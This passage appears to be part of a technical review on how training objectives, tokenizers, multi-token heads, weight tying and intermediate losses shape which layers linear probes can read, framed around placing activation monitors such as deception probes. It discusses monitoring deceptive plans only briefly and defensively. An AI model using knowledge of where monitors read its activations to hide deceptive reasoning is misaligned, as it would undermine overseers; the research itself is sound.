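Even in this comparison, the models differed in more than their prediction target. The next-token model uses only the words to the left, while the other two use the whole sentence. The masked model trained for a million steps and the others until they converged. On a separate similarity measure, the masked model and the translation encoder were closer to each other than to the next-token model, by a wider margin than different random starts would explain. That could reflect what they predict, or just that both use the whole sentence.

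In one case, the researchers separated two of these causes, input corruption and the prediction target. Rare tokens had an extreme influence on the activations of other tokens in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When the researchers retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of the input tokens replaced by random ones, the extreme influence disappeared, so this difference came from the corrupted input of masked training and had little to do with the prediction target.

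*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares next-token and masked training in more recent encoders, again with equal architecture, size and amount of data. It finds that next-token training followed by masked training is a data-efficient way to get strong text representations. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) examines which layers such a next-token phase acts on. With layers 0 to 7 frozen during that phase, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) over eight tasks fell from 61.6% to 59.3%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from the result of masked training alone. With layers 8 to 14 frozen, the score was 61.2%. The benefit therefore depended on changes in the lower layers, although such changes can still alter what a probe finds in higher layers.

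### Middle layers ahead of the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested models that were already trained: two next-token transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), a masked-token transformer (BERT) and a next-token model without attention (Mamba). They used each layer's output as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and scored it on 32 English tasks. Ten were classification tasks, including one on toxic conversations, which is close to what a safety monitor does. The others involved clustering, ranking and judging how similar two texts are.

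On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average lead ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will usually beat the last by luck, so a lead near 2% is weak evidence. A 16% lead averaged over many tasks is harder to attribute to luck.

BERT's middle layers also had an advantage over its last layer, so the cause can't be specific to next-token training. Voita and colleagues' results suggest a simpler reason that covers both kinds of language model, which is that the top layers specialize in predicting one particular token and information about the rest of the text becomes less prominent. This is also consistent with the last-position argument for next-token models, since later predictions can't use a position's final activation.

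### The dip in entropy

A second pattern did divide the models. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the tokens of a prompt spread out at each layer, using *matrix-based entropy*. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token's activation, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue, divided by their sum, gives the share pᵢ of the total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The general formula is

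S_α = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α,

and as α approaches 1, the setting they mostly use, it becomes the ordinary entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The value is high when the tokens spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Two tokens are enough to show how it behaves.

| Activations of the two tokens | Eigenvalues | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 0 |
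| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100, 1 | 0.08 |

The tokens in the second row are identical. In the third row they are as distinct as in the first, but one is ten times longer, and the entropy is still close to zero.

On Wikipedia text, entropy in Pythia-410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to compression. They argue that a model with access only to earlier tokens filters out details in its middle layers, while less filtering is necessary in BERT because it processes every token at once.

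Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to a much narrower cause, similar to the third row of the table. In the models they studied, the first token's activation grows to between a thousand and ten thousand times its usual length within the first few layers. If M is its squared length and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens' activations, the largest share p₁ is at least M/(M + R). If the first token's activation is a thousand times as long as each of a thousand others, p₁ is at least 0.999 and the entropy is at most about 0.02 bits out of a possible 10, regardless of the directions of the other activations.

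They tested this in Llama-3-8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token, which stopped the token from growing. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

So a dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model has compressed the text. The oversized activation is nearly the same for every input, and a probe that reads a later position doesn't include it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps make middle layers readable, and their linear probes did best at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75. But in Llama-3-8B the first token's activation is huge in almost every layer, so the dip can't show which layer is best there.

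Li and Subramani's survey of language models found that in models with very large mid-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions account for at least half of the variance in those layers. In others, such as OLMo-2-7B, hundreds of directions are needed to reach that share. Yet linear probes halfway through both models identified a word's inflection (for example, whether a noun is plural) with the same 95.9% accuracy. For this concept at least, the concentration of variance did not visibly affect probe accuracy.

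### Next-patch image models

Images offer another way to test the role of the objective, because researchers have trained image transformers to predict the next piece of a picture as a language model predicts the next word. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* describes an early example, OpenAI's iGPT, which treats an image as a sequence of pixels. The paper explores both a next-pixel objective and a masked one, a pairing suited to isolating the effect of the loss. AIM, from *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), predicts patches, small squares of the image, instead of pixels. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on 2 billion images reached 84.0% accuracy on the ImageNet object classes with its main network frozen.

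Skean and colleagues probed every layer of AIM and four other image transformers for the ImageNet classes. ViT learns from labelled images, BEiT and MAE reconstruct hidden patches, and DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different views of an image. Probe accuracy rose through to the last layer in these four, but in AIM it peaked at an intermediate layer, where entropy also dipped. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) lists iGPT, AIM and the video model Toto as models whose intermediate layers do best.

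Skean and colleagues conclude from this that next-token or next-patch training is the main cause of the pattern in both language and vision. The image results show that the pattern is not limited to text. They are weaker evidence that the objective causes it, because only one of the five models predicts the next patch and the other four differ from it in more than the loss.

The match between the training target and the probed concept could explain part of the difference. ViT is trained on object-class labels, so classes should be most readable in its last layer. DINOv2's objective rewards information that survives cropping and recolouring, as the identity of the main object usually does. The more relevant comparison is therefore between the two masked models. MAE uses a separate decoder for reconstruction, so its encoder is more like Voita and colleagues' translation encoder than like BERT.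 Other studies also report different depth curves for masked autoencoders such as MAE.

### Is next-token training the cause?

Skean and colleagues' language comparison has similar problems. Besides their objective, Pythia and BERT differ in training text, number of layers and direction of attention. Pythia also normalises activations before each attention or feed-forward step, whereas BERT does so afterwards. This difference could matter a great deal, because *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that changing the normalisation in transformers of Pythia's type can suppress the oversized activations. If those activations cause the dip, an engineer could remove it without changing the objective. Normalisation can't explain the image results so easily, since ViT and MAE also normalise before each step and showed no mid-depth peak in accuracy.

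Mamba provides the better-matched comparison. The versions that Skean and colleagues measured have 370 million parameters for Mamba and 410 million for Pythia, and both learned to predict the next token on the same large collection of text. The main difference is how information moves between positions. Mamba has no attention and instead carries a running state h through the text. In simplified form,

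h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and y_t = C h_t + D x_t,

where x_t is the input at position t, y_t is the output and the capital letters are learned matrices. With almost the same objective, data and size, Mamba's entropy curve was much flatter. Next-token training is therefore not enough to produce a deep dip.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) finds that token activations become alike faster with depth in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba than in a transformer of the same size, so the flat curve doesn't show that Mamba keeps its tokens more distinct. The paper measures the average squared distance between token activations, relative to their squared length. A single token with a very large activation is far from every other token, so it keeps this measure high while pushing entropy towards zero. The two results may partly reflect the same oversized first token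 in the transformer.

Existing models that match on one property often differ on another. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) pairs Mamba-2.8B with Qwen2.5-32B because both have 64 layers, but the Qwen model is more than ten times as large. The same problem arises when comparing next-token models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole text from noise. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) describes separating the effect of the objective from those of architecture and initialisation as a central challenge in this comparison.

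Skean and colleagues also measured two models that other researchers had made from Llama 3 by letting attention run in both directions and training further. The one with only unsupervised training had higher entropy than the original, while the one that also had supervised training had lower entropy. Entropy therefore depends on the further training as well as on whether the model can see the whole text.

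Next-token training may still contribute to the entropy dip in transformers, and AIM is the best evidence that it does. But middle layers also have an advantage in BERT, which isn't trained on next-token prediction, and in Mamba, which lacks the deep dip. An engineer choosing a layer for a monitor therefore has little reason to look for the point of lowest entropy.

### Word identity and inflection

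Researchers have long suspected that all transformers process language in the same order. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that BERT handles the steps of a traditional language-processing system in identifiable regions of the network. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) warn against explaining BERT by layer depth. They found other, stronger regularities once they accounted for token position, training rounds and random seeds.

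To see whether newer models resemble BERT, Li and Subramani probed for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes on English at the start, middle and end of five models.

| Model | Dictionary form (%) | Inflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8, 66.5, 50.7 | 93.4, 97.7, 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 91.4, 67.3, 30.9 | 93.9, 97.2, 95.5 |
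| GPT-2 Small | 84.0, 67.1, 53.0 | 93.9, 97.1, 90.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0, 86.5, 77.2 | 94.2, 97.4, 95.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4, 79.6, 74.9 | 91.2, 97.4, 96.2 |

Only the last three are next-token models, but all five show a similar pattern. The dictionary form becomes less linearly readable with depth, while inflection stays above 90% and is slightly easier to read at the middle depth. BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small, which both have 12 layers, differ by at most 2.3 percentage points on the dictionary form at these three depths.

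Li and Subramani's random-label control supports the idea that word identity fades. In BERT-Base, the control score for inflection (accuracy minus selectivity) fell from 58.6% at the start to 34.2% at the end. Training seems to cause the loss, because in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on the dictionary form was lower at later checkpoints than at early ones, while accuracy on inflection hardly changed.

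The BERT result is hard to reconcile with the masked model of Voita and colleagues, which recovered the identity of its tokens in the top two layers. In BERT-Base, accuracy on the dictionary form instead falls from 56.4% to 50.7% over the last quarter of the network. The difference in method may partly explain this, since Voita and colleagues clustered activations and the BERT study fitted linear probes. Another possible explanation is BERT's output head, which has a hidden layer before the matrix that scores tokens. The final activation can therefore contain the token's identity in a form that a linear probe can't read. DeBERTa-v3, where the decline is steepest, learns to detect replaced tokens instead of naming missing ones, so its training objective does even less to make the word easy to read from the last layer.

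Li and Subramani's models differ in data, size and architecture as well as objective, so their survey can't isolate the effect of the objective. It suggests that the choice of concept can matter more than the objective. At the last layer of BERT-Base, the two properties of the same word are 44 percentage points apart, far more than the gap between BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small on either property. But both are properties of single words, while deception usually depends on a whole passage, so its depth curve may not resemble either of theirs.

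## Changing a language model's output layer

The networks in these comparisons differed in what they learned to predict, and usually in several other ways. A developer can also keep next-token prediction and change only the output end of the model, such as which matrix scores the tokens, what counts as one token, how many future tokens the model predicts, and which layers have their own loss.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

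Researchers can measure how close an inner layer is to a finished prediction by applying the output head to it. The *logit lens* takes the activation h after some layer, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W:

logits = W · norm(h).

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers. It is in effect a linear probe for the next token that needs no training, because it uses the output head's weights.

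It works only if the layer stores its prediction in the directions that the output head uses. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produces no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. The same paper introduces the *tuned lens*, which first passes the activation through a learned matrix A and offset b:

logits = W · norm(Ah + b).

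Each layer has its own A and b, fitted to make the lens match the model's final prediction. With this correction, the earlier layers of GPT-Neo also gave interpretable predictions. Those layers already contained information about the next token, but not in the directions that W reads.

The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_v log₂(p_v/q_v), where p_v is the probability of token v in the model's final prediction and q_v is its probability in the lens's prediction. If the final prediction gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each and the lens gives them 1/4 each, the divergence is 1 bit.

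Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied tuned lenses to four ordinary next-token models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026). After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the final layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which of them ranked first.

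Gupta and colleagues supported this last result with an intervention. They copied an activation from a sentiment question into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D if they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after the options had gathered at the top.

Both lenses test only for the next token. A layer can contain a readable concept that has no effect on that token, so a poor lens prediction doesn't rule out a good monitor at the same layer.

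### One matrix for input and output tokens

A language model first looks up a vector for each input token in an embedding matrix E, and at the end scores each possible output token with the matrix W. Under *weight tying*, E and W are the same matrix. GPT-2, BERT and Gemma use one matrix for both, while Pythia, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have two. Tying reduces the number of parameters, which matters most in small models because the two matrices hold a larger share of the parameters there (73% in Pythia-70M, compared with 9% in Pythia-2.8B).

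A tied model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and these two uses conflict. If every row had the same length and the model passed the vector for "cat" straight to the output head, "cat" would get the highest score, because no other vector of that length has a larger dot product with it. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so the layers have to move the activation away from the input token before it reaches the output head. With two separate matrices, the model can learn input vectors that don't have this problem.

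Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tested whether a shared matrix more closely resembles an input matrix or an output matrix. They compared a version of OLMo-1B that has a shared matrix with one that has separate input and output matrices. Independently trained models can use different directions for the same purpose, so the researchers fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices before measuring the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The shared matrix was closer to the separate output matrix (average similarity 0.719) than to the separate input matrix (0.525).

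They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two matrices, and measured the tuned-lens divergence at the input layer:

| Models (shared matrix; separate matrices) | Neighbours in common with output matrix | Neighbours in common with input matrix | Divergence, shared (bits) | Divergence, separate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B; OLMo-1B-0724 | 73% | 50% | 9.2 | 7.0 |
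| GPT-Neo-2.7B; Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B; Qwen3-8B | 71% | 37% | 25 | 12 |

A tied model's shared matrix probably ends up more like an output matrix than an input matrix because the output head is next to the loss and gets stronger gradients. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient to the shared matrix over the first 1,000 steps. To test this explanation, they multiplied the gradient from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix's similarity to a separate output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to a separate input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small, so the experiment leaves most of the bias unexplained. It also didn't test whether rebalancing the gradients narrows the gap in the early layers.

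That gap is harder to interpret than the similarities. At a divergence of 9.2 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model will eventually predict about 1/590 of their final probability, on a geometric average. At 7.0 bits, the fraction is 1/128. In all three pairs, the tied model had the higher divergence in the early layers, and the difference shrank with depth. In the two larger pairs, most of that decrease occurred by around layer 10.

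Some of the divergences are too high to be explained by the activations alone. GPT-Neo has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a lens that ignored its input and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. The fitted lens did worse, at 17 bits. Lopardo and colleagues trained the lenses for the same number of steps, so part of the gap may be because lenses for tied models take longer to fit.

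The paired models also differ in more than their matrices. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the Dolma text collection, Qwen3-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B, and each setting had only one training run. The effect has the same direction in all three pairs, so its direction is more credible than its size in any one pair.

A logit lens result doesn't measure how well a probe can read other concepts in the early layers. Li and Subramani's survey provides a rough check. At the start of the network, linear probes identified a word's dictionary form almost as well in GPT-2 Small, which ties its weights, as in Llama-3-8B, which doesn't. The gap between Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, both untied, was much larger. There is little reason to expect weight tying to affect a monitor that reads a middle layer, although it might affect a logit lens on an early layer.

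### What counts as one output token

The loss scores one token at a time, so the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, determines how much the model must compute at each position. If 578 is a single token, the model must compute all three digits at once, rather than leaving the second and third for later positions as it could if it wrote the number digit by digit.

Changing a language model's tokenizer normally changes both its input and its output. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two by training small four-layer transformers on addition problems with sums up to 999. All the networks shared a vocabulary with a token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could present the addends as whole numbers or as digits, and independently require the sum in either form.

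All numbers were written backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A network that adds from the units upwards then never needs a later digit to work out the current one. Right after the equals sign, a network that outputs one digit at a time must output only the 8. The input already determines the other digits of the sum, but the loss at that position does not reward computing them.

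The researchers trained linear probes to read each digit of the sum from the activation at the equals sign after each of the four layers. In both groups of networks with digit-by-digit output, the probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance (about 10%) at every layer. In both groups with whole-number output, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The form of the input made little difference.

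The last layer's activation must single out one of 1,000 number tokens, but each digit may not be linearly readable from it. In the networks with whole numbers as both input and output, the linear probe for the units digit was noticeably weaker than a probe with a hidden layer. The networks' own errors may explain part of this, since they got only 86% of units digits right. The representation may also be partly nonlinear. For a linear probe to work well, the rows of W for all the numbers ending in 8, for example, need to have something in common, as the rows for place names do in Wang's analysis.

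Baeumel and colleagues then repeated the experiment with numbers in the ordinary order. The first digit of the sum can now depend on later digits. In 347 + 285 = 632, the network has to account for the carry from the tens to output the 6. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the last layer, for networks that output digits one at a time.

| Input | Order of digits | Second digit of the sum | Third digit of the sum |
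|---|---|---|---|
| digits | reversed | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| digits | ordinary | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| whole numbers | reversed | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| whole numbers | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The loss at the equals sign still scores only the first digit in all four rows. The network computes some of the later digits when they help it predict the first. When the digits are in the ordinary order, the form of the input also makes a large difference, so the rule that only the output tokens matter holds only if each digit can be computed without the later ones.

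Large language models differ in the same way. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits. If the result carries over to these models, a probe placed just before an answer could read the answer's last digit in Llama 3 but fail at every layer of Qwen 2, where an engineer would have to probe a later position. There is no direct evidence for this, because researchers can't vary a large model's input and output tokens separately without retraining it.

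This experiment gives a reason to compare token positions as well as layers when a monitor fails on a new model. It doesn't predict how well a deception probe would transfer between tokenizers, because deception isn't a component of a token.

### Extra linear heads for later tokens

A model can also learn to predict several tokens from each position, using a separate output head for each token. Each extra head adds a cross-entropy term to the loss. Developers use these heads to improve performance on tasks such as coding, and to speed up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them in one pass. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way.

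The simplest extra head is a second matrix U that reads the same final activation h as W does. If U predicts the token after next, its probabilities for any two tokens a and b satisfy

log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b)·h,

where u_a and u_b are rows of U. This is the same relation that holds for W and the next token. Because the head can only take weighted sums, it can predict well only if the log-odds for the later token are linearly readable from h. If they aren't, training lowers the loss by changing the layers below until they are.

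The Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit, gives a small example.

| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after next is 0 | Log-odds for the extra head |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1.1 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | as high as possible |

Next-token training alone doesn't require the last layer to distinguish the three beliefs. An extra linear head has to produce a different output for each belief, so h has to differ along the direction u₀ − u₁. A linear probe on the last layer could then distinguish them.

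The gradient shows how this pressure reaches the rest of the network. Let x and x′ be lists with a 1 for the correct next token and the correct token after next, and 0 everywhere else. If p and p′ are the two heads' predictions and λ is the weight on the extra loss, the gradient with respect to h is

Wᵀ(p − x) + λUᵀ(p′ − x′).

The first term is zero along any direction that shifts all of W's logits equally, but the second term can be non-zero. Information in a direction that had no effect on the next-token loss can therefore become useful once the model has a second head.

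### Heads with a transformer layer

The argument fails if the extra head has its own transformer layer, because the layer's nonlinear step can compute something that isn't linearly readable from h. In the film-review network, for example, a head with one hidden layer could have predicted "disliked" from layer 1, where no linear probe could read it. The head's attention can also use information from earlier positions, so the activation at the current position doesn't need to contain that information.

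In an ordinary transformer, no later prediction can use a position's final activation, because no attention layer follows it. An extra head with attention adds one, so the final activation at position 3 can affect the extra head's predictions at positions 4, 5 and so on, and the losses on those predictions send gradients back to it. These gradients can train the end of the shared network to keep information for later positions, though not necessarily in linear form.

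*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) introduced heads of this kind to large next-token models, with one transformer layer per predicted token and all heads working in parallel. DeepSeek-V3, released the same year, puts them in sequence. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, describe how each of its modules works:

1. It takes the activation produced by the main network or by the previous module, and the embedding of the next token in the training text.
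2. It normalises both, joins them into one list of 2d numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix to get back to d numbers.
3. It passes the result through its own transformer layer and then through the main model's unembedding matrix, which predicts the following token.

DeepSeek-V3 has one such module, so it learns to predict two tokens at each position. The weight on the second loss starts at 0.3 and later falls to 0.1.

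The module receives the next token, so its prediction task differs from a parallel head's. In the Zero-One-Random example, if that token is a 0, the correct probabilities that another 0 follows are 1/3, 0 and 1 in the three cases. Predicting them still requires information about the position in the cycle, but the module can recover that information from a nonlinear encoding in h or fetch it from other positions.

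Teoh reports that many leading models have adopted sequential modules like DeepSeek's. The linear guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the design an engineer is most likely to encounter.

*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) avoids extra heads by inserting extra tokens, called registers, into the text during training. Each register learns to predict a token several places ahead. Registers can attend to the ordinary tokens before them, but ordinary tokens can't attend to registers. Because registers read from ordinary tokens through the attention layers, an ordinary token's final activation has no direct role in a register's prediction, and any pressure to store information about later tokens acts on the inputs to those layers.

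### What extra heads do to the final activation

Czinczoll and colleagues trained 24-layer models of about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters with different kinds of extra head. They fitted linear probes to the final activation to predict tokens one to 20 places ahead. The models with extra heads generally did better than the next-token model at predicting tokens beyond the next one.

The model with linear heads was trained to predict up to four tokens ahead, and its probes had their largest advantage over those on the next-token model at distances of two to five tokens. This fits the derivation, although the model with linear heads also learned from 21% more text. Beyond 11 tokens, its probes did worse than those on the next-token model, which more text alone would be unlikely to cause. Heads with transformer layers also made later tokens easier to read, although their design does not require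 this.

The gain comes with a drawback. The next table compares the models' next-token error with performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained separate models with the same kinds of head for Countdown.

| Training | Perplexity per byte (lower is better) | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.683 | 46.4% |
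| Linear heads | 1.698 | 55.8% |
| Parallel transformer-layer heads | 1.712 | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 1.762 | 55.4% |
| LightMTP, predicting four hidden states | 1.683 | 54.0% |

The last row is the paper's own method. Its extra head predicts the model's own layer-16 activations, rather than tokens, for the next four positions, somewhat like the hidden-layer targets used in vision. On Countdown, most models with extra heads were also more likely than the next-token model to choose a first step that left the target reachable. This suggests that these models use information about later steps, whereas the probes show only that the information is readable.

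Teoh attributes part of the harm from extra heads to noise. The extra head's error p′ − x′ equals (p′ − q) + (q − x′), where q is the model's prediction of the same token from the position just before it. Training with only the p′ − q term improved next-token prediction at every model size Teoh tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The benefit of extra heads therefore depends on the loss as well as the shape of the head.

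Performance alone isn't enough to tell which kind of head a model had. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) compared four linear heads with four transformer-layer heads in models of 1.3 billion parameters. The next-token loss was 1.19 bits per byte with linear heads and 1.18 with transformer-layer heads, compared with 1.08 for ordinary training. The paper describes linear heads as essentially linear probes of the hidden state, but it doesn't compare what other probes could read from the two kinds of model.

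In their transformer-layer design, the heads replace the model's top layers rather than adding to them, so the last shared activation no longer feeds the unembedding matrix directly. Anyone comparing relative depths has to decide whether to count the head's layer.

Training with extra heads can affect a model even after the heads are removed. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict four tokens at once. After the researchers removed its extra heads and fine-tuned it on next-token prediction for programming problems, it did better than a model trained only on next-token prediction. So the extra losses had changed the shared layers in a useful way.

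But the directions that encode later tokens may not last. Aynetdinov and Akbik trained some models with all heads at first, then dropped the heads one by one. By the end of training, the dropped heads no longer sped up text generation in models with ordinary word-piece tokens. The shared layers had apparently stopped storing later tokens in a form the old heads could use, though a newly fitted probe might still find them. An activation monitor fitted before such a change would have the same problem.

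No published experiment appears to probe every layer of matched models trained with and without extra heads. Czinczoll and colleagues probed only the last layer, and only for upcoming tokens. The gradient from the extra loss passes through all the shared layers, so it could make information about later tokens readable from the middle of the network onwards or only near the end. The effect of the extra loss on concepts such as deception is also unknown. If a model's deceptive plan affects the next few tokens, extra heads might make the plan easier to read, but four tokens is short compared with a typical answer.

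### Losses at intermediate layers

Training can also apply the output head directly to inner layers to allow *early exit*, in which the model stops computing as soon as an inner layer predicts the next token well enough. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) shows why ordinary models gain little from early exit. When Llama 7B completed a short program, the logit lens showed that it needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to arrive at each final token. The correct token "range" was already the top prediction at layer 7 in one case, but the prediction changed between layers 22 and 26 before returning to it.

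LayerSkip therefore adds a next-token loss at many layers, all using the same output head. The total loss is

J = Σ_l c_l · CE(W·norm(h_l), next token),

where CE is cross-entropy, h_l is the activation after layer l, and the weights c_l add up to 1. Later layers get larger weights. In a four-layer model at the strongest setting, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In a 32-layer model at the same setting, the first 16 layers together have only 12% of the total weight. Using every exit at every training step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues activate only some of the exits at a time.

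With these losses, the log-odds relation applies at the inner layers too. For layer 10 to predict well, the choice between any two next tokens must be linearly readable there, in the same directions as at the final layer. This could improve the logit lens either because the network computes the next token earlier or because it only rotates information that was already there into the directions that W reads.

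Elhoushi and colleagues report that their training makes predictions from the earlier layers more accurate. They measured accuracy using the shared output head, so the result fits either explanation. Fitting a separate probe at each layer could distinguish the two, because a probe finds the best directions for that layer whether or not they match W.

The losses may not be the only cause. LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training, never the first layer and most often the last. When upper layers are often skipped, the model has to make its predictions earlier, even without losses at the earlier layers. Comparing the ordinary model with the full LayerSkip version can't separate the effect of the losses from the effect of skipping layers.

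Looped language models take the idea further by passing each activation through the same group of layers several times, and training usually includes next-token losses after earlier loops as well as the last. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* that this also makes the early loops more informative about tokens further ahead. They trained small extra weight matrices that let a single loop draft several tokens at once, which made generation up to 5.1 times as fast on average in models with four loops. However, the drafting loop can also use the final-loop results for all earlier tokens, so the speed-up alone doesn't show how much information about later tokens the early-loop activations contained.

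These experiments concern next-token predictions. Other concepts could move to earlier layers too, or they could become harder to read there. The top layers of ordinary language models specialise in predicting one particular token, and losses at inner layers might start that specialisation in earlier layers. But every layer below the last supplies information to later positions through attention, so training also favours keeping more information than the next token requires. An engineer moving a monitor to an early-exit model would have to fit probes at every layer again, because the original model's best layer may no longer be best.

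## Image classifiers trained with nine different losses

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of the loss's effect than language models, because experiments on language models seldom change only the loss and then probe for concepts other than tokens. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 residual blocks, to sort photographs into the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. They trained eight networks with each of nine losses, keeping the architecture and data fixed.

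They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the final layer's activations on eight other image datasets. Many categories in these datasets, such as particular models of car, aren't ImageNet labels. The classifiers' accuracy, called *linear transfer*, therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can use the final layer to recognize concepts that the loss didn't score.

### How the loss shapes the final activation

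Let x be the final activation, w_k the output head's weights for class k and b_k an offset, so that class k gets the logit z_k = w_k·x + b_k. If c is the correct class, softmax cross-entropy is

L = −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The loss depends only on the gaps between logits. Two photographs of the same class can have very different activations as long as the correct logit is much larger than the others in both, and the network can widen the gap just by making the activation vector x longer. Once the correct class has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to zero, so the loss does little to make the two photographs' activations more similar.

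With cosine softmax, a longer x doesn't help. The logits are

z_k = cos(w_k, x)/τ + b_k,

where τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose that x is perpendicular to the weight vectors of the other 999 classes and that the offsets are zero. To give the correct class a probability of 0.99, x needs a cosine of only about 0.12 with that class's weight vector if τ is 0.01. If τ is 0.08 it needs 0.92, so every photograph of the class has to lie within about 23 degrees of the same direction.

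Squared error sets a target for each logit:

L = (1/K) [κ(z_c − M)² + Σ_{k≠c} z_k²],

where K is the number of classes, M is the target for the correct class and κ sets how much that class counts. Overshooting the target costs as much as undershooting it. The loss reaches zero only if all photographs of a class produce identical logits.

The other six losses are variants of cross-entropy. Label smoothing assigns a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and dropout sets random entries of x to zero during training. The remaining three penalise large weights in the output head, penalise large logits, or fix the norm of the logit vector.

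### Better classifiers with less transferable features

To measure how tightly a network groups each class, Kornblith and colleagues used *class separation*,

R² = 1 − d_within/d_total.

Here d_within is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the feature vectors of two images of the same class, and d_total is the average for any two images. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if the vectors within each class all point in the same direction. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and Cars and Pets are two of the eight transfer datasets.

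| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
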